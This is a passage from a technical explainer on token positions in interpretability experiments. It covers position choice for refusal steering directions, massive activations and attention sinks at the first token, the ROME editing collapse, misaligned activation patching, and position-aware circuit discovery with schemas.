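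No position is best for every model. The two linear methods select the same position in four of the seven models where both found one. *COSMIC* selects a different position in six of eight models when only the kind of steering changes. Several positions probably contain a usable direction, since *COSMIC* generally steers about as well as the earlier method even where they select different positions.

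The last position, −1, needs particular care because the model predicts the first token of its answer there. In Llama 3.1 70B, similarity at the other four positions peaks between layers 25 and 35, but at −1 it rises steeply after that. Siu and colleagues think directions from these later layers can alter the activations without changing whether the model refuses, so they discard candidates at −1 from layers beyond where the other positions typically peak.

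System text can also change which position and layer are chosen. Siu and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to refuse everything. The position and layer stayed the same in 10 of 12 cases when the instruction was only in the prompts used to choose among the candidates, but the position stayed the same in only two when it was also in the prompts used to calculate the candidates. Ordinary system text would probably have less effect, since this instruction is far more extreme than a default message about the date.

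Using position −5 rather than −1 is a legitimate choice, and two studies that choose differently may both be correct about their own position. But −5 becomes an indexing error if the template is not the one the researcher had in mind. If someone reuses −5 for Llama 3.1 8B but forgets the generation prompt, it falls on the word "that" in the example instruction and on other words in other instructions. The code still averages 180 vectors of each kind and returns a direction, but the vectors no longer come from the same token.

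To tell these cases apart, readers need to know the token as well as the index. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* lists the chosen position and layer for each model, such as position −1 and layer 15 of 24 for Qwen 1.8B, and prints the chat templates with the post-instruction tokens highlighted. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, also highlights post-instruction tokens in its Llama 3 template. A complete description would also state whether the prompt included a generation prompt and any default system text.

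## Why is the first position unlike all the others?

Leaving out the BOS token shifts every index by one and puts a different token at position 0. In most language models, the activations at position 0 look very different from those at later positions. An experiment that patches position 0 or includes it in an average can therefore mislead even when every index is correct.

### A token with nothing before it

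In each attention head, a token divides a total weight of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. The token at position 0 has none before it, so it gives itself the full weight in every head. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attention at this position reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix. If $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the two matrices that head $h$ applies to the tokens it attends to, then, leaving out normalization,

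$$\mathrm{Attention}(x_0) = \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x_0.$$

The vector at position 0 depends only on which token is there. If it is the BOS token, the vector is the same in every prompt, and patching it from one prompt into another has exactly zero effect.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it is larger than 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median at its layer. They found such activations in many models, at only a few tokens:

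| Model | Largest activation | Median | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | the first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | the first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token. In Llama 2 7B, they occupy two of the hidden state's 4,096 components, appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

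Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on which token it is. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary at position 0, at least 98.4% of them produced massive activations in each of the seven models tested. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral 7B is an exception. Its massive activations occur at the first full stop, unless there is a BOS token at position 0, in which case they occur at the BOS token instead.

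Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the large values to one or two early layers, where the feed-forward network strongly amplifies vectors that point in a particular direction. The fixed matrix described above turns the first token's vector towards that direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the large values appear abruptly in one layer. Researchers still debate the details. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the large values to a single component of the feed-forward network's input, and argues that an explanation published earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

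Because of these large values, the next attention or feed-forward step receives almost the same vector whatever the first word was. Before each such step, a Llama model rescales the vector so that its root mean square is 1. With the two largest activations of Llama 2 7B, this means dividing by about 48, so a component of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004.

Massive activations also distort ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes part of the model's state to see whether it matters. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, but it stayed at 5.47 when they set the activations to their average values instead. A researcher who zeroes the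 first word's vector in this model could conclude that the word is essential, even though any other word in its place would have worked as well.

This does not hold for every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2 raises perplexity only from 30.42 to 30.57.

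### The attention sink

Later tokens give much of their attention to the first token, even when it has no bearing on the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear just before layer 3, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. The rescaled vector at such a token is nearly constant, so a head can learn to attend to that token by default.

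*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes a reason this helps. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers would make their vectors hard to tell apart. A head cannot attend to nothing, since its attention weights must add up to 1. Attending to the BOS token has nearly the same effect, because that token adds very little to the vector. In one of the paper's examples, a head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

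In the same paper, removing the BOS token from Gemma 7B also made the attention patterns much smoother, with each token drawing on more of the others. Patching measures how information moves between tokens, so running it without the BOS token could give different results for the same model.

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together but do not have to. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Normalizing each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Adding gates that depend on the current token's vector nearly eliminated both, with little effect on perplexity. A researcher working on a new model therefore needs to measure activations and attention at the first position rather than assume they behave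 as in Llama 2.

### What happens without a BOS token

Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without the BOS token. The table gives perplexity on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | With BOS token | Without BOS token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
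| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |

Without the BOS token, Gemma 7B and the two Gemma 2 models have no massive activations and predict text badly. Interpretability results from such a run would apply to a broken model. In Llama 2 and GPT-2, the first ordinary token has the massive activations instead, and overall performance hardly changes.

The BOS token may still matter for experiments on those models, despite the stable figures. Most of the test texts were 4,096 tokens long, so even a large change at the first few tokens would barely affect the average. But in a ten-token patching prompt, position 0 is a tenth of the text and may hold the word under study.

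### How the first position broke a model-editing method

The clearest case of position 0 causing a failure comes from model editing, which changes a fact in a model by altering its weights. Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in the same paper as their experiments on the last subject token. ROME edits a matrix $W$ in one feed-forward layer. At the last token of the subject, the layer computes a vector $k$, called the key, and multiplies it by $W$ to get a value.

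To make a model name Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump as president of the United States, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. It then changes $W$ so that the key for "the United States" gives $v_*$. For the edit to work in different contexts, ROME puts various random texts in front of the subject and averages the resulting keys to get $\bar k$. The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top \bar k},$$

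where the matrix $C$ summarizes the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $\bar k$ cancels the denominator and gives $v_*$, as intended.

In practice, some single edits ruined the whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that in almost all of these cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The failure came from a mismatch between the formula and the code. In some places the code used $\bar k$, and in others it used $k^u$, the key computed without any text in front. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), who found the same fault independently in *Rebuilding ROME*, write out what the code added to $W$:

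$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - W k^u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u}.$$

For most subjects, $k^u$ and $\bar k$ are similar and the substitution does little harm. But if the subject is the first token of the prompt, $k^u$ comes from position 0, while $\bar k$ comes from later positions because other text precedes the subject. The two keys are then so different that the denominator is close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

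The table compares the average size of the denominator in normal and failed edits. It also gives the perplexity before editing and the highest perplexity after the failed edits, with the original code and with a corrected version that uses $\bar k$ throughout:

| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, failed edits | Perplexity before editing | After failed edits | With corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
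| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,085 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909 | 51.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,575 | 33.20 |

The faulty formula also shows why an edit could succeed on its own prompt while damaging the rest of the model. For any key $k$, the update changes the output by

$$\Delta_{\text{code}}\,k = (v_* - Wk^u)\cdot\frac{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u}.$$

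On the edited prompt, $k$ equals $k^u$, so the fraction is 1 and the model gives the new answer. When the same word appears later in a text, its key is close to $\bar k$. If the numerator is then about 9.60, the normal size for GPT-2 XL, and the denominator is 0.04, the change is 240 times too large.

The corrected code prevented the collapse, but in GPT-2 XL only 5.19% of the previously failed edits produced the new fact. The edit now matched the subject's key at later positions, while the test prompts still had the subject at position 0. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts as well, the success rate rose to 100%.

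### Evidence that the position was the cause

Moving the subject away from position 0 made its key look normal, while moving it there had the opposite effect. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had survived the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because their tokenizers put a special token at position 0, ahead of the subject. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, all three models collapsed too, and Llama 2's perplexity after the edits averaged about 67,000.

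Position encoding is at most part of the cause. Giving the first token the second token's position encoding lowered the average perplexity of the failed edits in GPT-2 XL from 19,878 to 1,398, which is still a collapse, and made little difference in GPT-J. A more likely explanation is that the first token can't attend to any other token. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other, the first token's vectors look like the rest.

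In GPT-2 XL, the keys at position 0 were also very similar to one another. At the edited layer, their average distance from their common centre was 0.578, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The difference appeared only after layer 8, so a test on an early layer would not have shown it.

Another 21 failures in Llama 2 7B, out of 21,919 cases in the dataset, remained unexplained. In each, the subject ended in a full stop, and the same edit did not harm the other models. Massive activations may explain these failures, though neither research group has tested this. Llama 2 7B has massive activations at the first full stop as well as the first token. Without added text, the subject's full stop is the first in the prompt. The examples of added text that Gupta and colleagues list contain full stops, so the subject's full stop is no longer the first when they are used. The two keys would then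 differ for the same reason as before. This would also fit the lack of harm to Mistral 7B, since its first full stop loses its massive activations when there is a BOS token.

### What has happened to ROME since

A fault in ROME's original code led earlier studies to conclude, mistakenly, that the method could not edit certain facts without breaking the model. Gupta and colleagues showed that the code caused these failures. They made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another and scored the result on whether the new facts held, whether they carried over to rephrased prompts, and whether other facts stayed the same. The original code scored 57.53 and the corrected version scored 80.20. Performance on other tasks still declined as edits accumulated.

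The fault was still reproducible in 2026. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used EasyEdit, a popular library of editing methods, to make three false edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Subject | Prompt | New answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | "China is located on the continent of" | Antarctica | perplexity rises 50-fold |
| Sri Lanka | "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" | Australia | almost no change in perplexity |
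| Germany | "The capital of Germany is" | Paris | normal |

"Sri Lanka" is safe although it starts the prompt, because ROME uses the last token of the subject, which is not at position 0.

Edits also have limits unrelated to this fault. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that edits to higher layers often fail on rephrased prompts, possibly because rephrasing changes the subject's key. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. In GPT-2 XL, removing the same 10% of the edited layer's weights restored the original fact for 82% of edits not used to choose those weights.

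### A content word at position 0

The same problem can affect patching even when the code is correct. Suppose a researcher patches the country token's vector between "China is located on the continent of" and the same sentence about Brazil. With a BOS token, the country is at position 1, and its vector can carry information about the country through the middle layers. Without a BOS token, the country is at position 0. Once the massive activations appear there, the rescaled vectors for "China" and "Brazil" are nearly identical, so patching has little effect from that layer on. The researcher might conclude that the model moves the information out of the word unusually early. This is a plausible risk, but no one has reported it as the cause of a published result.

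Two researchers could disagree about the same model and prompt because their software has different defaults. GPT-2's own tokenizer does not add a BOS token, but TransformerLens does, even for models trained without one. It does this because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). The same notes advise turning off this default when encoding only part of a prompt, since the extra token is a common source of off-by-one indexing errors.

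### Averages that include position 0

Probes and steering directions often use an average over all tokens, and a single massive activation can dominate it. Consider vectors with only two components. The first is large at position 0, and the second represents whether a review is positive (+1) or negative (−1). Let position 0 hold (2600, 0) in every review, and let all the other tokens hold (0, 1) in a positive review and (0, −1) in a negative one:

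| Review | Average over all tokens | Average without position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 10 tokens | (260, 0.9) | (0, 1) |
| Negative, 10 tokens | (260, −0.9) | (0, −1) |
| Negative, 20 tokens | (130, −0.95) | (0, −1) |

With position 0 included, the two 10-token reviews have a cosine similarity of 0.99998. Without it, their similarity is −1, the lowest possible. A probe could still recover the property from the second component if the researcher rescales the components first, but a method based on similarity or distance would not detect it.

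The error in the last row is more misleading. The first component is 2600 divided by the number of tokens, so it depends only on length. If negative reviews in a dataset tend to be longer, a probe can separate the two classes by length alone and appear to have found sentiment. A steering direction calculated from the first and third rows would be (130, 1.85), which points almost entirely along the first component, even though that component doesn't encode sentiment.

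Leaving position 0 out of the average solves the problem for GPT-2, but not for Llama 2 7B, which has massive activations at the first full stop too. Given the complications with padding and duplicated BOS tokens in the previous section, it is safer to find the tokens with unusually large vectors and exclude them, whatever their position.

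## What happens to activation patching when the tokens of two prompts do not line up?

Activation patching usually applies one index to two different runs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the replacement as

$$h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x'),$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $x$ is the target prompt and $x'$ is the source prompt. The same $t$ appears on both sides. The result is meaningful only if the token at position $t$ has the same role in both prompts, and one extra token early in either prompt is enough to break this.

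### One extra token

Li, Guo and colleagues give the example of patching between "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Suppose a researcher replaces "Rome" with "Nuuk", the capital of Greenland, and the tokenizer splits it into "Nu" and "uk":

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BOS | Paris | is | the | capital | of | |
| Source | BOS | Nu | uk | is | the | capital | of |

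At position 1, "Paris" receives the vector of "Nu", which can't depend on the rest of the name. The vector of "uk", the first that can represent the whole name, goes into "is", and every later patch is also one position off. The vector of the source's final token is never used, because the target has no position 6.

The error matters most at the end of the prompt. A model predicts the next word from the last layer's vector at the final token. If the prompts lined up, patching that vector would reproduce the source run's prediction exactly. Here, position 5 receives the vector from "capital", so the patched model predicts whatever would follow "Nuuk is the capital", which is probably "of". If the score is the logit of "Greenland" minus the logit of "France", it depends on two unlikely words and could take almost any value.

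Counting from the end of each prompt solves the problem in this example. Position −1 is "of" in both, and position −5 pairs "uk" with "Paris". But this works only because the prompts differ in one place. If a two-token name replaces a one-token name both at the start of a prompt and near its end, counting from either end misaligns the words in between.

GPT-2's learned position encoding makes the two copies of "is" differ at the input even when the researcher pairs them correctly, so part of any patching effect there could come from the change of position.

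Equal length does not guarantee matching roles either. The task with John and Mary from the first section is called indirect object identification (IOI), and its prompts come in two orders:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

Both prompts have the same number of tokens and the same answer, "Mary." But the name that comes first is the answer in one prompt and the repeated name in the other. Averaging over both orders at that position mixes these two roles, so Haklay and colleagues treat the two orders as separate datasets. Researchers sometimes swap the order on purpose, and Heimersheim and Nanda list this swap among the changes that can show whether a component tracks a name or its place in the sentence.

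Patching software may not warn about unequal lengths. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers. The library patches between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Because the two usually differ in length, it copies activations position by position until the shorter sequence ends. The activations for the shared prompt are identical, so any effect comes from patching the answers, whose tokens match only by index. If the source is shorter, the patch also misses the target's final token, from which the score is usually computed.

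This behaviour is documented and isn't a fault, and the library compares whole components, not individual tokens. But a component's measured effect may still partly reflect the lengths of the two answers.

### How misaddressed examples dilute an average

Researchers usually report an average over many pairs, which can hide the misaligned ones. Suppose a share $p$ of $N$ examples is misaddressed. Let $E$ be the average effect at the intended token and $W$ the average effect at the token that the patch hits by mistake. The effects add up to $(1-p)N E + pN W$, and dividing by $N$ gives

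$$E_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,E + p\,W.$$

As a constructed illustration, let the true effect be 0.60 and the effect at the wrong token 0.05:

| Share misaddressed | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

Suppose the researcher compares two groups of names. The tokenizer keeps every name in the first group whole, so $p = 0$, but splits 80% of the names in the second. The true effect is the same in both groups, but the measured effects are 0.60 and 0.16, so the model appears to have a mechanism for the first group that is nearly missing for the second.

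The error can also make a small effect look large. If patching the intended token has a true effect of 0.05 and patching its neighbour has an effect of 0.60, then patching the neighbour by mistake in 80% of the examples gives an average measured effect of 0.49.

A researcher who knows $p$ and $W$ can solve the equation for $E$. For the second group, $E = (0.16 - 0.8 \times 0.05)/0.2 = 0.60$. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any random error in the measured average by five. The estimate also comes only from names that the tokenizer kept whole. To find out whether the model processes split names differently, the researcher has to correct the indices and run the experiment again.

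### Replacing tokens or adding noise

Researchers usually keep prompts aligned by replacing the key words with others that have the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs of factual prompts from the dataset that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-2 XL.

Some questions cannot be studied with such pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how language models recover from corrupted text, including text with missing words or added distractions. Both change the number of tokens, so the paper limits its patching of pretrained models to replaced and misspelled words, and leaves out any pair whose two versions differ in token count. A misspelling often splits a word into more tokens, so this rule probably removes many misspelled examples.

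Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the key words. This avoids the problem because both runs use the same token sequence. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement and found that the two can identify different parts of the model as important.

In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, researchers patched the outputs of the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but not when it was corrupted by replacing tokens. Across different numbers of patched layers, the highest effect was two to five times larger with noise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated effect.

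They also patched each attention head of GPT-2 Small on 500 IOI prompts and counted the heads that stood out from the average. Earlier work had sorted the heads that matter for this task into classes. Noise and replacement gave different counts in four of five classes when the score was the probability of the answer. The counts differed in only one class, the heads that detect a repeated name, when the score was the logit difference.

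Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything the model normally receives. The behavior of head 10 in layer 0 supports this. The head normally helps by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. With noise, that attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head looked harmful on all three scores they used, though less so on the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens instead of adding noise. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had rarely used noise recently, especially because it can fail to corrupt the prompt. The model may still give the right answer when the noise is just below the original level. So noise solves the token alignment problem but is a poor substitute for a well-matched pair of prompts.

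When one prompt is made by replacing words in the other, patching traces only what differs between them, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "is the leader of" can reveal components that identify the leader, but not those that register that the answer is a country. If only swaps of equal length are possible, that restriction also affects which components a study can find.

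### Keeping only the words that fit

Many studies go further and use only words that are a single token. The original IOI dataset uses single-token names, and Haklay and colleagues use 32 single-token professions in an experiment on gender bias.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, represent facts as capital letters in artificial logic problems. They keep the prompts and the written reasoning identical in length, so the correct token and its alternative have the same position. This lets them patch exactly the token before each decision, such as which rule to apply. Patching 30 of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B (about 3%) at these tokens restored nearly all of the difference for two of the three kinds of decision.

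Nguyen and colleagues label a head by the position where patching it matters. They call it a reading head if that position is in the changed facts or rules, and a decision head if it is the token before a decision. A misaligned patch could therefore give a head the wrong label. Such tight control makes the problems unlike ordinary text, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to free-form reasoning.

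*What's in a Name?* uses a less restrictive filter. Drug names can have several tokens, but a real name and its three altered versions must have the same number of tokens, and so must the full prompts. These requirements, along with a minimum difference in the answer's probability, leave 168 sets.

Filtering for single tokens favours frequent words, because tokenizers keep those whole. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether frequency matters. The researchers gave five Pythia models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", in which the correct next token is D, and drew the tokens from four frequency bands. For each band, they searched for a circuit, a small set of model components and connections that is enough to perform the task.

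The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So for this copying task, results from frequent tokens would not have been misleading. The study does not show whether this also holds for split words, because even its rare items were single tokens in the vocabulary.

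A dataset that fits one tokenizer can also fail with another. The Greater-Than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. GPT-2 Small gets 100% of these right and Llama 3 8B gets 0%, according to Haklay and colleagues. Llama 3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so its training data presumably never contained a year split into two two-digit tokens. The model continues the prompt with white space instead of a number.

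All the prompts in this dataset line up in both models, so comparing their lengths would not reveal the problem. A researcher could wrongly conclude that Llama 3 8B cannot compare years.

Another option is to make the lengths equal with padding tokens. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) does this before patching between a prompt and the model's own response. Padding makes every index valid, but it does not align tokens that play the same role.

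*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of reasoning models, pads each segment of the prompt separately on the left, so that corresponding segments end at the same position. This padding may change the model's answer, so the study discards samples with an absolute logit difference above 5 after alignment. A logit difference of 5 means one token is about 148 times as likely as another, so this rule could leave considerable distortions in the data.

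### Patching by role

Instead of changing the prompts, a researcher can use a separate index for each run. If $t_r(x)$ is the position of role $r$ in prompt $x$, the replacement becomes

$$h_{\ell,\,t_r(x)}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,\,t_r(x')}(x').$$

For the role "last token of the subject", $t_r$ is 1 in the prompt about Paris and 2 in the prompt about Nuuk. The patch then copies the activation at "uk" to the position of "Paris", and likewise pairs "of" with "of". Results are averaged by role, so prompts of different lengths can be combined. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, combines templates this way, with separate averages for positions before, at and after the target word or letter.

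The researcher has to decide in advance which roles matter, and the analysis omits any token without a role. In the IOI task, the researchers who created the dataset identified five roles by hand, including both mentions of the repeated name and the last token of the prompt. A role may cover several tokens. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma 2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, allows several tokens to share one position in its circuits, so it need not remove longer words.

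Chat template markers can also serve as roles. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3 4B weighs short-term against long-term rewards. The researchers chose a version of the model that writes no reasoning before its answer, partly because reasoning text would shift the tokens and make the two runs harder to align. They also compared activations at the four tokens where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Vectors for short-term and long-term preferences overlap heavily at the first of these tokens and are clearly separate at the last.

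Between such markers, a researcher could match tokens by relative position. A stretch of four tokens would then match the first, third, fifth and seventh tokens of a stretch of seven. The other three would have no match, and the matched tokens might have different roles. Results at the markers are safer, because the markers line up exactly.

### What summing over positions hides

Many automatic methods for finding circuits avoid the alignment problem by ignoring position. They score each edge, meaning a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing what passes from component $u$ to component $v$ as

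$$g(u,v) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$. The method then adds up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this:

- **Cancellation:** an edge with scores of +100 at one position and −95 at another has a sum of only 5. It ranks below an edge that scores 10 at each of three positions.
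- **Overestimation:** an edge that scores 60 at a single position ranks below one that scores 25 at each of three positions, although its largest effect is more than twice as strong.

They measured both on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. For cancellation, they ranked the edges once by the sum of absolute scores, which can't cancel, and once after summing the signed scores over positions. For overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked edges that differ between two rankings:

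| Comparison | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 17.1 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Control | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Overestimation | 17.5 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Control | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The differences are four to seven times as large as the controls, so chance variation between samples does not explain them. They are largest among the highest-ranked edges, which are most likely to end up in a circuit.

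However, circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, as they did in the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied.

Scores can also cancel across examples. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text, patching pairs of prompts in both directions. A change that raises the rating in one direction should lower it in the other, so adding the uncorrected scores could cancel out a real effect. The paper corrects for direction before adding the scores.

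### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues' alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions. An attention head at position $t$ compares its query vector with the key vector from each position up to $t$, then uses the resulting weights to sum the value vectors from those positions. PEAP therefore scores three edges for each pair of positions, one each for the query, key and value.

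For each edge, PEAP replaces one of these vectors with its counterpart from the altered prompt, recalculates the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. Replacing a value doesn't change the attention weights. If the head gives position 3 a weight of 0.7 and the value there changes by 2, the output changes by 1.4 (ignoring the head's final matrix). With a gradient of 0.5, the edge's score is 0.7. Replacing a key is more complicated, because it changes the attention weights of all the positions.

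The algorithm builds a circuit by starting from the model's output at the final token and repeatedly adding whichever edge connected to the circuit so far has the highest absolute score. Haklay and colleagues then disable all other edges and measure two kinds of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the full model's score, and hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token.

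On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference comes from counting, because a position-blind circuit has to include an edge at every position, so one useful connection can count 12 times in a 12-token prompt. The comparison still shows that most of these connections matter at only a few positions.

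### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

PEAP alone still requires aligned prompts if the researcher wants to average scores across examples. Haklay and colleagues solve this with schemas, which divide every prompt in a dataset into the same ordered list of labelled spans. For example:

| Span | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Article | The | The |
| Subject | war | Black Plague |
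| Verb | lasted | lasted |
| Preposition | from | from |

The software calculates scores for the actual tokens, adds up those that belong to the same pair of spans and averages the sums over the dataset $D$. If $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to the span-level edge $e$, then

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e').$$

To test the resulting circuit on a prompt, the software converts each chosen edge back into all its token-level edges. In effect, a schema assigns a role to every token, so the analysis leaves none out.

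Writing schemas by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them and apply them to each prompt. In one version, Claude also received a gradient-based mask marking the tokens that most influenced the model under study.

They tested GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than and IOI, and Llama 3 8B on IOI and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect which person a model thinks a pronoun refers to. In all four cases, schema-based circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-blind circuits did. Schemas written with the mask did about as well as those written by people.

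### What a wrong span hides

Schemas prevent scores from cancelling between spans, but the formula for $g_S$ adds signed scores within each span, so opposite effects within a long span can still cancel. For example, if an edge scores +40 at "Black" and −35 at "Plague", its score for the subject is 5.

In the Greater-Than task, the original and altered prompts differ only in the last two digits of the starting year, for example 1741 and 1701. Schemas written by people, or by the language model with the mask, separated these digits from the first two. Without the mask, the model put all four digits into one span, which was too wide to isolate the change. Small circuits based on this span were less faithful than those based on the other schemas, but larger ones were more faithful.

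Spans can also have the wrong boundaries. The software checks that each token is in exactly one span and that the spans are in the right order, and it removes prompts that fail. A prompt can pass these checks with a word in the wrong span, and Haklay and colleagues keep such prompts because they have no general way to detect them automatically. The language model and a person applying the same schema labelled between 81.5% and 100% of spans identically, depending on the task and schema.

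Llama 3 8B had the lowest figure, on one of the two IOI orders without the mask. If 18.5% of the examples had a wrong span for the token under study, the illustrative effect of 0.60 would fall to 0.50 under the dilution formula. The actual loss could be larger or smaller, because mistakes probably concentrate in certain spans and a misplaced comma matters less than a misplaced name.

High faithfulness does not prove that the spans are right, because the software uses the same kind of labels to build a circuit and to test it. If a schema put both names of an IOI prompt into one span, the circuit would keep the edges for both names and could still give the right answer, but it would not show which name the model uses. Haklay and colleagues note that merging the names would have allowed a single schema for both name orders, but they rejected this option because it mixes the two signals.

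The automatic schemas also varied between attempts. Haklay and colleagues ran the procedure three times for each case and reported the run with the most valid prompts in their main results. The share of valid prompts in individual runs ranged from 48.1% to 100%. The circuits' faithfulness was fairly consistent across runs for Greater-Than and IOI, which suggests that their advantage over position-blind circuits did not depend on which run was reported. The differences between kinds of schema are less certain. On IOI in Llama 3 8B, the automatic schemas slightly outperformed the human one in the main run, but there was no clear difference across all three runs.

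### Has a corrected index changed a published result?

A search of research preprints found no published patching result that changed after someone corrected a token index. This is only weak evidence that no result has changed this way, because the search would miss corrections made only in a code repository. The ROME fault described in the previous section did lead to mistaken conclusions, but they were about model editing, and the fault came from mixing two versions of a vector rather than from misaligned prompts.

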